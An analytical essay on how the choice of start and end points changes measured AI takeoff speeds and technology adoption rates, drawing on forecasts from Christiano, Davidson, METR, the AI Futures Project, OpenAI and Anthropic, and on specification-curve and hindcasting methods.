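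*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, uses the growth of the world economy instead. It defines takeoff as slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years must end before the one year begins, because otherwise any one-year doubling, together with the three years before it, would count as a four-year doubling. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, so it takes more than 20 years to double.

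Christiano's test depends on the order of events and not on a duration, and a small change can tip a takeoff from slow to fast. Suppose economic growth starts at 3 percent a year and the growth rate itself then rises exponentially, at a rate of a per year. Takeoff is slow if

e^a + e^(−4a) ≤ 2

Takeoff is slow if the growth rate takes at least 12.7 months to double, and fast if it takes less. The first one-year doubling of output begins after 4.4 years if the growth rate doubles every 13 months, and after 4.0 years if it doubles every 12 months.

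Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate 100 percent. Its model takes the gap in effective compute (computing power combined with the efficiency of algorithms) between these two levels and divides it by the speed at which developers close it. Davidson's best guess was that the higher level needs about ten thousand times as much effective compute as the lower one, and he gave takeoff roughly even odds of lasting less than three years. Closing that gap in three years would require effective compute to grow about 22-fold a year. Starting at 5 percent of tasks would widen the gap and lengthen the takeoff, even if AI developed in the same way.

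The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of milestones that ends with superintelligence. The first is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), describes two more. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the project's scenario *AI 2027* showed "a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence" during 2027.

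| Definition | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence |
| Christiano | A four-year doubling of world output | A one-year doubling of world output |
| Davidson | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do 100% of cognitive tasks |
| AI Futures Project | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |

The same takeoff can be slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's. Suppose world output doubles between the start of 2030 and the end of 2033, then doubles again during 2035. Machines reach human level in June 2035 and superintelligence three days later. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition because output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, and fast by Bostrom's because machines go from human level to superintelligence in days.

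People also mean different things by the end of a takeoff. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several events people have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, including AI taking over AI research, a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer matter in practice, and human extinction. These events could be years apart.

### One path, several durations

Suppose two forecasters agree that the share of tasks AI can automate will follow a logistic curve:

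f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−k(t − t₀))

Here f is the share, k is the growth parameter and t₀ is the date when the share reaches 50 percent. The time needed to go from a share of x to a share of y is

(1/k) × [ln(y/(1 − y)) − ln(x/(1 − x))]

The table uses a growth parameter of 1 a year and an illustrative date of January 2030 for the share reaching 50 percent. With these values, the share reaches 99 percent in August 2034.

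| Share at the start of takeoff | Date | Years until the share is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | May 2025 | 9.2 |
| 5% | January 2027 | 7.5 |
| 20% | August 2028 | 6.0 |
| 50% | January 2030 | 4.6 |

If both forecasters call any takeoff shorter than five years fast, the one who measures from 1 percent automation predicts a slow takeoff and the one who measures from 50 percent predicts a fast one. Yet they expect the same share to be automated on every date, so no future measurement of automation could show one right and the other wrong.

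Forecasters who disagree about k can also get the same takeoff length. One who starts at 1 percent and believes that k is 2 gets a takeoff of 4.6 years, because doubling k halves every duration. Another who starts at 50 percent and believes that k is 1 also gets 4.6 years. But if AI can automate 20 percent of tasks today, the first expects it to reach 99 percent in three years and the second expects it to take six.

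A simple way to tell these cases apart is to ask each forecaster when they expect AI to reach 5, 20, 50 and 99 percent. If the dates match, any remaining disagreement is about what happens at each level. One forecaster may care about unemployment, which could become serious at 20 percent, and so want to count the early years. The other may care about AI speeding up its own development, which they think hardly matters until AI does most of the research.

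Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the second forecaster some support. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is 1.25 times as fast at 20 percent, 2 times at 50 percent, 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. On the path above, the speed takes 1.4 years to rise from 1.25 to 2 times the usual pace, then only 4.6 years to rise from 2 to 100 times.

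Combining the two formulas also shows why it is so hard to find a natural starting point. The speedup minus 1 equals f/(1 − f), which on a logistic curve is the exponential e^(k(t − t₀)). With k equal to 1, the speedup minus 1 doubles every 8.3 months throughout the automation process, so there is no date when its growth pattern changes.

The end point needs as much care as the start, because a logistic curve that levels off at 100 percent never reaches it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) therefore forecasts the date of 99 percent automation. In the AI Futures Project's model, the automation of coding follows a curve that levels off above 100 percent, by default at 105, so that full automation has a date. On the path above, going from 20 to 100 percent would take 4.4 years with a ceiling of 105 percent and 6.0 years with a ceiling of 101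 percent. Nobody can measure this ceiling today, but the choice between these two values changes the length of takeoff as much as moving the start from 5 to 20 percent does.

### From past data to the first milestone

Forecasters usually estimate the path of AI progress from past data. The year in which that data starts affects the fitted growth rate, which affects the date of the first milestone and often the length of the takeoff that follows.

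The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave more weight to the faster trend since 2024, which cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. If AI needs ten more doublings to become an Automated Coder, this brings the date forward by 10 to 15 months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the shorter doubling time.

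Forecasts depend less on the growth rate than on whether it will change. In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR warns that the AI Futures model is highly sensitive to its "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which sets how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. According to METR, changing this parameter can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for estimating it. Under one set of the model's other assumptions, a purely exponential trend gave a date of 2035.

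There is a good argument that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and exponential growth can't reach infinity in a finite time. Forecasters can't tell from this argument when the acceleration begins or how strong it is, so they have to estimate both from past data.

The invented series used earlier, in which a capability doubled every 7 months for 60 months and then every 4 months for 24 months, shows how the starting point of the data and the assumed acceleration interact. Three analysts use it to forecast ten more doublings. The first uses only the data after the change and assumes steady growth. The second also assumes steady growth but uses all the data. The third uses all the data but assumes that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last. That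 percentage is about 7 percent if the curve passes through the beginning of the series, the change and the end.

| Data used | Assumed growth | Next doubling (months) | Ten more doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the change | Steady | 4.0 | 40 |
| Whole series | Steady | 5.8 | 58 |
| Whole series | Accelerating | 3.0 | 22 |

Starting earlier thus gives both the slowest forecast and the fastest. The old data lower the average growth rate if the analyst assumes steady growth, but they become evidence that progress is speeding up if the analyst allows for acceleration. On the third analyst's curve, the capability becomes infinite within three and a half years. Readers therefore need to know the assumed curve to tell whether a forecaster's choice of window favours a short or a long timeline.

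Lifland and colleagues acknowledged these weaknesses in August 2026. They wrote that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about how much the time horizon trend will accelerate. They now prefer to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus 1 is doubling and extrapolate to the level of an Automated Coder.

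Under Amdahl's law, this assumes the same exponential as the logistic path above. It avoids the problem of converting hours into automation, but it depends heavily on the earliest estimates. If the true uplift at the first survey was 1.10 but the survey found 1.05, the starting value is half what it should be, and the trend includes a doubling that never happened. Few people could tell whether a tool was saving them 5 or 10 percent of their time.

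### From the first milestone to superintelligence

The growth rate used to date the first milestone often also determines the length of the takeoff. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI progress with *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They calculated that at that rate, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

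Counting from April 2025, when the scenario came out, reproduces their result. The scenario's takeoff starts 21 months after that date, at the beginning of 2027, and ends 33 months after it, at the end of 2027. Dividing both numbers by the estimated pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so takeoff starts 11 months later than in the scenario and lasts about 18 months instead of 12. By July, the preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to 75 percent, which would give a takeoff of 16 months, from August 2027 to December 2028.

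Using one multiplier for both periods is a strong assumption, because a shortfall in the first might not recur in the second. Human programmers and growing computing power drove most of the progress in 2025, while AI systems would drive most of it in a takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't treat the calculation as their forecast. They expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, which would delay takeoff, and they counted the help from AI separately.

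### The November 2026 update

In November, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. From that assessment, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be otherwise. Crediting AI with 80 percent of the increase in METR's 1.9-fold acceleration gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). By this measure, the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

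The project's model had not predicted this. In forecasts made less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. The forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

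They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Linear trend in AI's skill at choosing what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
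| Full model, keeping only runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Two of these forecasts change with what is assumed about the past. The method based on the Capabilities Index gives December 2027 if staff reports of past uplift are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and the whole speedup has happened since. The full model gives February 2027 when the forecasters require only that the speedup was 1.7 in November. The date moves later when they also require that it was 1.2 in May, because the typical run that reached 1.7 in November had been growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months implies.

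A simple extrapolation shows how strong this effect can be. We can assume that the speedup minus 1 grows exponentially and estimate when AI will make progress ten times as fast.

| Speedup in May 2026 | Speedup in November 2026 | Doubling time of the speedup minus 1 (months) | Tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | July 2027 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | November 2027 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 7.4 | Early 2029 |

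The three rows are the same for the present and differ only in how much AI was helping six months earlier. That difference moves the date by more than a year and a half, and AI's earlier contribution is even harder to measure than its current one.

The agreement between the project's methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic, on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on reports from AI company staff. METR's lower estimate, which covers all developers' models, is 1.4. If AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase this represents, the speedup would be about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the result on this broader measure would not have been very surprising.

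The reason to take the update seriously is that METR saw more evidence than it could publish. Mowshowitz thinks its report contains only the part of the argument that Anthropic allowed it to make, and that the full case is stronger. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. These findings matter more than the exact ratio, although outsiders can't check the evidence for them. Mowshowitz still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

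The update also changed the headline milestone from the Automated Coder, the focus of earlier updates, to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which comes later. The headline date moved by about a year, from "mid-2028" in early 2026 to "2027" in November, but the forecast moved by more than that because "mid-2028" was for the easier milestone.

### The argument that takeoff has already begun

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his personal blog that "the takeoff has started" (Fortune, 2025). By OpenAI's account, its median researcher still used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, so Altman's starting point came well before agents became central to the company's research.

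The evidence for this position is much better now. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, its agents together ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too.

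EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November estimates of how often coding agents succeed, for tasks the agents completed without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's findings in three steps to argue that AI must be helping researchers far more than a doubling of progress suggests.

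AI capability depends on training compute and algorithms. If algorithms provided half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If they provided two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

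Faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace after several months takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times as much. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12. If better models raise this further and each gain leads to the next, the simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain. The calculation squares the result of its first step, which magnifies any error there. For example, if progress is 1.4 times as fast and algorithms provided half of the earlier progress, then algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast, which needs only 3.2 times as much labour. The staff reports provide a separate check, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and METR itself has found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

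In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also argued that takeoff can begin before full automation. It objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

### The argument that takeoff starts when AI does most of the research

People who prefer a later starting point can cite the same OpenAI reports. In September, the company wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. In the previous six months, over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. In November, OpenAI stated that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

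The agents' success rate also varies by type of work. From August to mid-October, it was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. It warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of agent use.

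On this view, today's AI is a very good tool. Compilers and cheaper chips also helped people build better computers, but no one treats the invention of the compiler as the start of a takeoff. The decisive change comes when progress no longer depends on how fast people can work. Until then, the pace of human decisions limits how quickly better AI leads to faster research.

Those who think takeoff has begun need to explain how researchers can be ten times as productive when OpenAI's figures show agents failing at more than half of their tasks without human help. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup requires AI to do 90 percent of the work, while doing 46 percent gives a speedup of only 1.9. They can reply that these figures count a task as a failure if a person steps in once, even if the agent did nearly everything. The figures also come from a different company than the tenfold estimate,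 and from tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which may be harder than average.

Those who prefer a later start need to explain why progress at Anthropic has already sped up. They could answer that METR's lowest estimate was only 1.1, or that Anthropic began training models to reason later than OpenAI did. But METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and success on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Both findings are surprising if AI's contribution stays small until the last tasks are automated.

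The OpenAI figures also give a rough estimate of k, the growth parameter in the logistic formula. Going from 23 to 46 percent in seven months implies a value of 1.8 a year, and going from 13 to 35 percent implies 2.2, about twice the value in the worked example. At these rates, agents would complete about 92 percent of both kinds of task by March 2028, the date by which OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, and 99 percent during the first half of 2029. Each estimate rests on only two data points, and OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. True growth is faster than estimated if researchers now hand over harder work, and slower if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

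Davidson's starting point doesn't settle the dispute either, because its date depends on which tasks count. Agents passed 20 percent on OpenAI's 2-to-4-hour research tasks by March 2026, but Davidson's threshold covers cognitive work across the whole economy. It is also based on what AI could readily do, which may be far more than companies use it for so far.

Mowshowitz accepts that self-improvement has no single starting moment but still finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun in earnest. By then, people are less and less involved, and each advance can be expected to bring the next one sooner. This starting point is later than Altman's and earlier than full automation, but two observers could still place it a year apart.

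A company that promises to act when takeoff begins needs a more definite starting date. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, the company meets it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's own work is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that it already has. On a related question, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

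The threshold depends on the period chosen for comparison, which accounts of METR's report describe differently. Cotra compares the year from October 2025 with the twelve months before it, while Mowshowitz says the earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Suppose an index rose by 24 points over those 19 months, 20 of them in the last twelve, and then by 32 points in the following year. Progress in that year would be 2.1 times as fast as in the longer period but only 1.6 times as fast as in the shorter one. Anthropic's rule uses the fastest sustained rate. If twelve months is long enough to count as sustained, the shorter period would apply and the company would not yet have crossed its threshold.

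## Testing whether a conclusion survives a different start

A claim that one technology spread faster than another, or that progress has sped up, may hold for some starting points but not others. An analyst can test this by recalculating the result under every defensible rule for choosing the starting point, checking which starting point would have given the best forecasts in the past, or assigning probabilities to the possible start dates.

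### Reporting every defensible result

Social scientists face a similar problem when they can analyse the same data in several reasonable ways. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposes running all the reasonable analyses and reporting the whole range of results. An analysis is reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another one.

Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a study that found hurricanes with feminine names killed more people, supposedly because people took them less seriously. Critics published four letters in reply, with other analyses in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues identified 1,728 reasonable analyses. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and most were above zero, but only 37 were statistically significant.

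They also tested whether chance could have produced these results. They shuffled the hurricanes' names many times, which removed any real link between names and deaths, and reran all 1,728 analyses after each shuffle. This test doesn't work for the starting points of three technologies, because there are too few cases to shuffle. A grid of start rules can therefore show how much a result varies, but not how likely the pattern is to arise by chance.

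### Generative AI, the internet and the PC

The claim that generative AI spread faster than the internet and the PC suits such a grid. The end point is use by 40 percent of Americans. Generative AI was at or above that level in Bick and colleagues' surveys in late 2024, so November 2024 is a cautious date for reaching it. A straight line between the survey figures given earlier puts the internet at 40 percent around the start of 2000 and computers around the start of 1992.

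The table shows three possible starting points for each technology and the years from each to 40 percent.

| Start rule | Generative AI | Internet | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | OpenAI's first GPT model, June 2018: 6.4 | First message from UCLA to Stanford, October 1969: 30.2 | Xerox's Alto, March 1973: 18.8 |
| First product | GPT-3 offered to outside developers, June 2020: 4.4 | Public dial-up access from a provider called The World, November 1989: 10.1 | Altair 8800, sold as a kit, January 1975: 17.0 |
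| Mass market | ChatGPT, November 2022: 2.0 | Opening to commercial traffic, April 1995: 4.7 | IBM PC, August 1981: 10.4 |

Generative AI took at most 6.4 years to reach 40 percent, while the PC took at least 10.4 years, so generative AI was faster in all nine combinations of start rules. The comparison with the internet is closer. The next table shows how many years sooner generative AI reached 40 percent.

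| Generative AI counted from | Internet from laboratory | Internet from first product | Internet from mass market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 23.8 | 3.7 | −1.7 |
| First product | 25.8 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Mass market | 28.2 | 8.1 | 2.7 |

The internet leads only if it is counted from its opening to commercial traffic and generative AI is counted from its beginnings in the laboratory. In another combination, generative AI leads by 0.3 years, which is too little to trust because the internet figures cover all ages and the AI surveys cover only people aged 18 to 64. If working-age people reached 40 percent internet use six months before everyone else, the internet would lead there too. Both combinations use a different starting rule for each technology. When the same rule applies to both, generative AI leads by 2.7 to 23.8 years.

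The evidence that generative AI spread faster than the internet and the PC is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio. When the same rule set the start date for each technology, generative AI spread 2.3 to 4.7 times as fast as the internet and 2.9 to 5.2 times as fast as the PC, depending on the rule. The largest lead over the internet comes from laboratory dates, but the largest lead over the PC comes from mass-market dates, so a writer could make AI's lead look larger by switching rules between comparisons.

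For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently re-examined a claim from each of 100 published studies. 34 percent of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow margin, but 74 percent led to the same conclusion, and 2 percent found the opposite effect.

### Which choices belong in the grid

The main objection to grids is that they give weak choices the same weight as strong ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, show how quickly flawed combinations can outnumber good ones. If an analysis involves five decisions, each with one good option and one poor one, only one of the 32 combinations (3 percent) is good throughout. If each decision has one good option out of three, the figure is 0.4 percent. The sound results can then be hard to find among the unsound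 ones.

Readers may also mistake the share of results for a probability. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss this "illusion of probability" in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* Generative AI spread faster than the internet in eight of nine combinations, but that doesn't mean there is an 89 percent chance that it spread faster. Adding a fourth, very early starting point for the internet would raise the share to 11 of 12 without adding any evidence.

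The best reply is to decide which choices fit the question before calculating anything. In *Many analyses*, tpmorris gives three conditions for a useful alternative analysis. It must estimate the same quantity and be able to give a different answer, and there must be real doubt about which answer to prefer. The right row of the first table then depends on the question, such as the laboratory row for the whole path from research to widespread use, or the mass-market row for consumer uptake. The mismatched combinations answer neither question, so they fail the first condition. They are still worth calculating as a criticism, because they show what a careless chart could lead people to believe.

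Screening out models can also go wrong. Auspurg argues that a few thoughtful models test robustness better than billions of regressions (summarised in Quantitative Social Research, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg*, 2025). Ganslmeier and Vlandas object in *Reply to Auspurg* (2025) that researchers disagree about which models are justified, so narrowing the set can assume away the uncertainty the test was meant to measure. They add that over 65 percent of the estimates in Auspurg's restricted set were statistically insignificant.

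For start rules, Auspurg's advice works well against mismatched pairs, but Ganslmeier and Vlandas's objection applies to the laboratory dates. All three laboratory dates in the table are for working systems. A historian might instead start with a key component, such as the first commercial microprocessor (1971), which gives the PC about 20 years. For generative AI, the equivalent might be the transformer (2017), the network design behind GPT, which gives 7 years. It might also be an influential neural language model that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2003, which gives almost 22 years and makes the PC slightly faster.

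Generative AI's lead over the PC therefore holds for every combination in the grid, but not under every definition of a beginning. The component rule can't settle the matter because it doesn't specify which component counts. When it is unclear whether options are equivalent, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend treating the analysis as exploratory, which here would mean reporting the component dates separately. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the full set of analyses in advance. An analyst could likewise publish the start rules before calculating any durations.

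### Forecasting from past dates

Unlike a grid, hindcasting can show which starting point is best for predicting a trend. The analyst picks a past date, fits the trend from each starting point using only the data available then, and compares the forecasts with what happened next.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for the costs of 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. Of the six formulas tested, the best was Wright's law, the experience curve described earlier. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind. The errors grew with the length of the forecast (the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 2.5 percentage points a year).

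Nagy and colleagues tested a formula that combined the two laws. It fitted past costs well, but its errors on new data were so large and erratic that they left it out of the final comparison. An AI trend that fits past data well may also predict poorly. Ge and colleagues compared their S-curve with METR's exponential on the same data they had used to fit the S-curve, and acknowledged that the comparison wasn't rigorous because their model had more parameters. Fitting both curves to an earlier part of the data and comparing how well they predicted the rest would have been a fairer test.

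Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested directly how much of the past to use. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For the main test, they estimated each trend from the latest five annual changes and applied it to the most recent cost, which produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error is

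(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of annual changes used, τ is the number of years ahead, and the unit is the technology's usual year-to-year variation, squared. The τ term comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and it shrinks as the window gets longer. For a forecast ten years ahead, the typical error is 7.7 units with five annual changes and 4.3 with sixteen.

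The real errors also fell as the window grew, and they were smallest with the longest window in the main comparison, sixteen changes. The squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts, because an unusually good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. The sample also makes the forecasts look somewhat better than they should, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to select those whose costs had clearly fallen. A forecaster in the past would not have known to leave out nuclear electricity, whose costs rose.

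### Which AI trend would have predicted 2026

We can run the same test on METR's time horizons because Kwa and colleagues published three doubling times in March 2025, each estimated over a different period. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes and extends each trend to the release dates of two later models.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time (days) | Forecast for November 2025 (hours) | Forecast for February 2026 (hours) |
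|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 212 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 2023 to early 2025 | 191 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 2024 only | 104 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| METR's later estimate | | 4.8 (Claude Opus 4.5) | About 12 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The shortest window gave much better forecasts than the others, although Kwa and colleagues had reasonably considered it too small to rely on. For February 2026, only its forecast falls within METR's confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For November 2026, its forecast of about 70 hours was too high, as the best reported model could finish tasks that take roughly a work week. The trend since 2019 predicted only 8 hours.

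This is consistent with Farmer and Lafond, who expected long windows to do best only if the underlying rate stays the same. The cost trends they studied were steady enough for long windows to work well, while the pace of AI progress changed. The AI test is also far smaller, with one forecasting date and a few overlapping outcomes. It shows that the recent window was right in 2025, but it can't establish whether recent windows are generally better.

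Epoch AI ran a similar test on the data behind its Capabilities Index. A straight line fitted to the scores up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Epoch had deliberately chosen a difficult date, just before the first reasoning models came out. Its later comparison of eight curves is stronger evidence because Epoch repeated the forecast after each new observation.

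Epoch also checked how often its method for detecting accelerations raises a false alarm. It simulated AI progress at a constant rate and counted an acceleration whenever the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. The method found an acceleration in 38 percent of these simulations on average, and in as many as 54 percent under some conditions. In the real data, the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the threshold. A doubling of the pace in this kind of index is therefore not enough evidence of a new trend on its own.

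Forecasts also depend on where the data end. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, estimate that time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. Kwa and colleagues also started in 2023 but used data only up to early 2025, and they got 191 days. Most of the difference comes from the extra models at the end of the newer dataset.

### Giving the start date probabilities

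Sometimes the rule for choosing a start is clear but the date isn't. For example, an analyst may count from a prototype's first run but know only that it happened between 1950 and 1956. If every date in that range is equally likely and the technology became widespread in 1980, the duration is between 24 and 30 years, with an average of 27.

Averaging rates takes more care, because the average rate is not the rate at the average duration. Suppose generative AI took between 2.0 and 6.4 years to reach 40 percent, with every duration equally likely. The average duration is 4.2 years, which implies 9.5 percentage points a year. But the average rate is 10.6 points a year, because the shortest durations give very high rates. The analyst should calculate the rate for each possible date first and then average the rates.

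It makes less sense to assign probabilities to a choice between start rules than to an uncertain date, because more research could date a prototype but couldn't show that it was the true beginning. Rohrer and colleagues describe a chart called a p-box that separates these two kinds of uncertainty by showing the lowest and highest probability that any of the options gives for each outcome.

Suppose generative AI was equally likely to have reached 40 percent at any time between November 2023 and November 2024. The chance that this took less than four years is 100 percent counting from ChatGPT, 60 percent from GPT-3's release to developers and zero from the first GPT. Averaging these gives 53 percent, which has no useful meaning. A p-box would instead show a range from 0 to 100 percent, because the answer depends on the start rule. The chance that it took less than ten years is 100 percent under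 all three rules.

An analyst who assigns probabilities to start rules should apply the same rule to every technology in a comparison. Suppose each of the three rules has a one-third chance. Choosing a rule separately for generative AI and the internet gives an 11 percent chance that the internet was faster. That chance drops to zero when both technologies share a rule, because it comes entirely from the pairing that dates generative AI from a laboratory model and the internet from a mass-market launch.

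The same method works for a trend whose break date is uncertain. In the invented series used earlier, the doubling time fell from 7 months to 4. Suppose an analyst doesn't know when this happened and starts the trend at a random date up to two years too early. The median estimate of the doubling time is then 4.7 months, and five more doublings would take between 20 and 25 months. That range covers only the uncertainty about the break date. If growth returned to its original pace, the five doublings would take 35 months.
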